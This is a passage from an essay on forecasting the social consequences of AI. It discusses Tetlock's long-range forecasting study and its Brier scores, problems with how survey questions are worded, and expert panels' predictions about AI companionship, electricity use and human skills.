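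Someone who predicts that people will become dependent on AI is answering "yes" to all three questions. If she gives each "yes" a 60 per cent chance, her whole claim has at most a 60 per cent chance of being right. The chance would be only 22 per cent if the answers were unrelated, but they probably aren't, since people who use AI all day get less practice working without it. If only the answer about wide use turned out to be "yes", she would have been right that AI would be popular, as Minitel was, but not that people would depend on it.

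Poor wording can spoil even a question that has a date and a threshold. The panel once asked its members to forecast what panellists would say in 2030 about the speed of AI progress. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the result was misleading as first reported, and the institute has since corrected it. Answers to such questions are easy to misread as probabilities. A panellist who expects 23 per cent of her colleagues to call progress rapid is not giving rapid progress a 23 per cent chance. She might be certain that it will be moderate and that 23 per cent of her colleagues will disagree.

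### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

Many structural consequences take decades to appear, and researchers have rarely been able to score probability forecasts over such long periods. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is an exception. It scores forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who estimated the chances of certain events within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of those forecasts came due in 2022.

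He had chosen subjects that change slowly. Both groups estimated which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers after a test explosion, and the 1997 group also estimated which borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. He left out countries such as Iceland, where the answer was too easy. Over 25 years the answer was yes to 12 per cent of the nuclear questions and 23 per cent of the border questions. The average Brier scores, across all three periods, were:

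| Forecaster | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| A rule that always gives the actual rate of change | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| A rule that always predicts no change | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The forecasters beat both rules on average, even though one rule used a rate of change that nobody could have known in advance. Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 72 per cent to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers and 9 per cent to those that didn't. The other forecasters gave 52 and 13 per cent. One specialist wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea tested one in 2006.

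Border specialists did no better than anyone else, and errors about borders grew two and a half times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the causes of nuclear proliferation are better understood. A forecaster can predict it fairly well by asking whether a country has a weapons programme, whether it feels that its survival is at risk, and whether allies or sanctions could dissuade it. They know of no equally good set of questions for borders.

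Tetlock's team acknowledges the study's weaknesses. It had few forecasters, and they spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of 10 per cent, so they rounded most of the small probabilities, and 65 per cent of all the answers were zero. The team also says that it biased the study by asking easy questions about a placid period of history.

Most forecasters also raised their estimates too little as the period grew longer. If an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening in five years and the annual risk stays the same, it has a 19 per cent chance in ten years and a 41 per cent chance in 25. The same arithmetic applies, if the risk is constant, to anyone who gives a 10 per cent chance of a disastrous AI failure by 2031 and is then asked about 2051.

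The questions about nuclear war show how hard it is to judge forecasts of risk. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5 per cent on average, and the others put it at 13 per cent. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, they would have scored worse, and we cannot tell from one outcome which group judged the danger correctly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's warning about AI and deterrence is hard to judge for the same reason.

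The study gives some support to long-range forecasts of consequences, but only where a forecaster can name the causes. It didn't compare forecasts of social effects with forecasts of devices, and its results apply to things that change slowly. AI use is not changing slowly if it is going to rise from 4 to 18 per cent of work hours in six years. The workers' share of American output has changed slowly for a century, and a rule of no change would have predicted it almost perfectly. Kulveit's group forecasts that the share will start to change faster, so it has to predict better than that rule when past data is least useful.

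### What the current panels ask

Several groups already survey people about the social effects of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked the most questions that can be scored against what happens. Besides work hours, it has asked what share of adults will use AI at least daily for companionship, emotional support, social interaction or a simulated relationship. That share was 6 per cent in 2025, and the median expert expected 15 per cent by 2030 and 30 per cent by 2040. The median expert also expected AI's share of American electricity use to rise from about 1 per cent to 7 per cent by 2030.

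Later surveys have covered broader effects. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers losses from cybercrime, the risk of large economies becoming less democratic, and when a major government will restrict the release of a model. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers possible benefits, including longer lives.

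In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public whether AI would make Americans better or worse at certain things over the next 20 years. Of the experts, 73 per cent expected people to become better at solving problems, compared with 49 per cent of the public. Around two-thirds of both groups expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships, as did 51 per cent of superforecasters.

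As the institute reports it, the question about problem-solving doesn't specify whether people would have AI to help them. In the experiment with Turkish students, the answer depended on whether they had that help. Two panellists who agreed completely about the future could therefore give opposite answers.

Experts were gloomier in *Being Human in 2035* (2025), a survey by Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University. It asked 301 experts how AI would change twelve human traits by 2035, and they expected mostly negative change in nine. Half expected mostly negative change in people's capacity and willingness to think deeply, while 21 per cent expected mostly positive change. For people's confidence in their own abilities, the figures were 48 and 16 per cent. These worries come close to the loss of skills that dependence involves, but the questions give a date but no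 measure or threshold, so in 2035 the experts and their critics could both say they had been right.

The Millennium Project, an international network of futurists, is asking experts how artificial general intelligence might affect "social coherence" by 2035. It uses a Delphi panel, in which participants see the group's answers and can revise their own. The panel is open until 31 December 2026, and the results will become scenarios for national workshops (Di Berardo, 2026, *Deadline extended*). The scenarios will probably raise good questions, as Kokotajlo's stories did, but someone else will have to add numerical estimates.

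None of the questions described here asks what would happen if an AI service stopped, or how well people could do the work without it. The companionship question, for example, would count someone who chats to an AI every day out of mild curiosity the same as someone who has nobody else to talk to.
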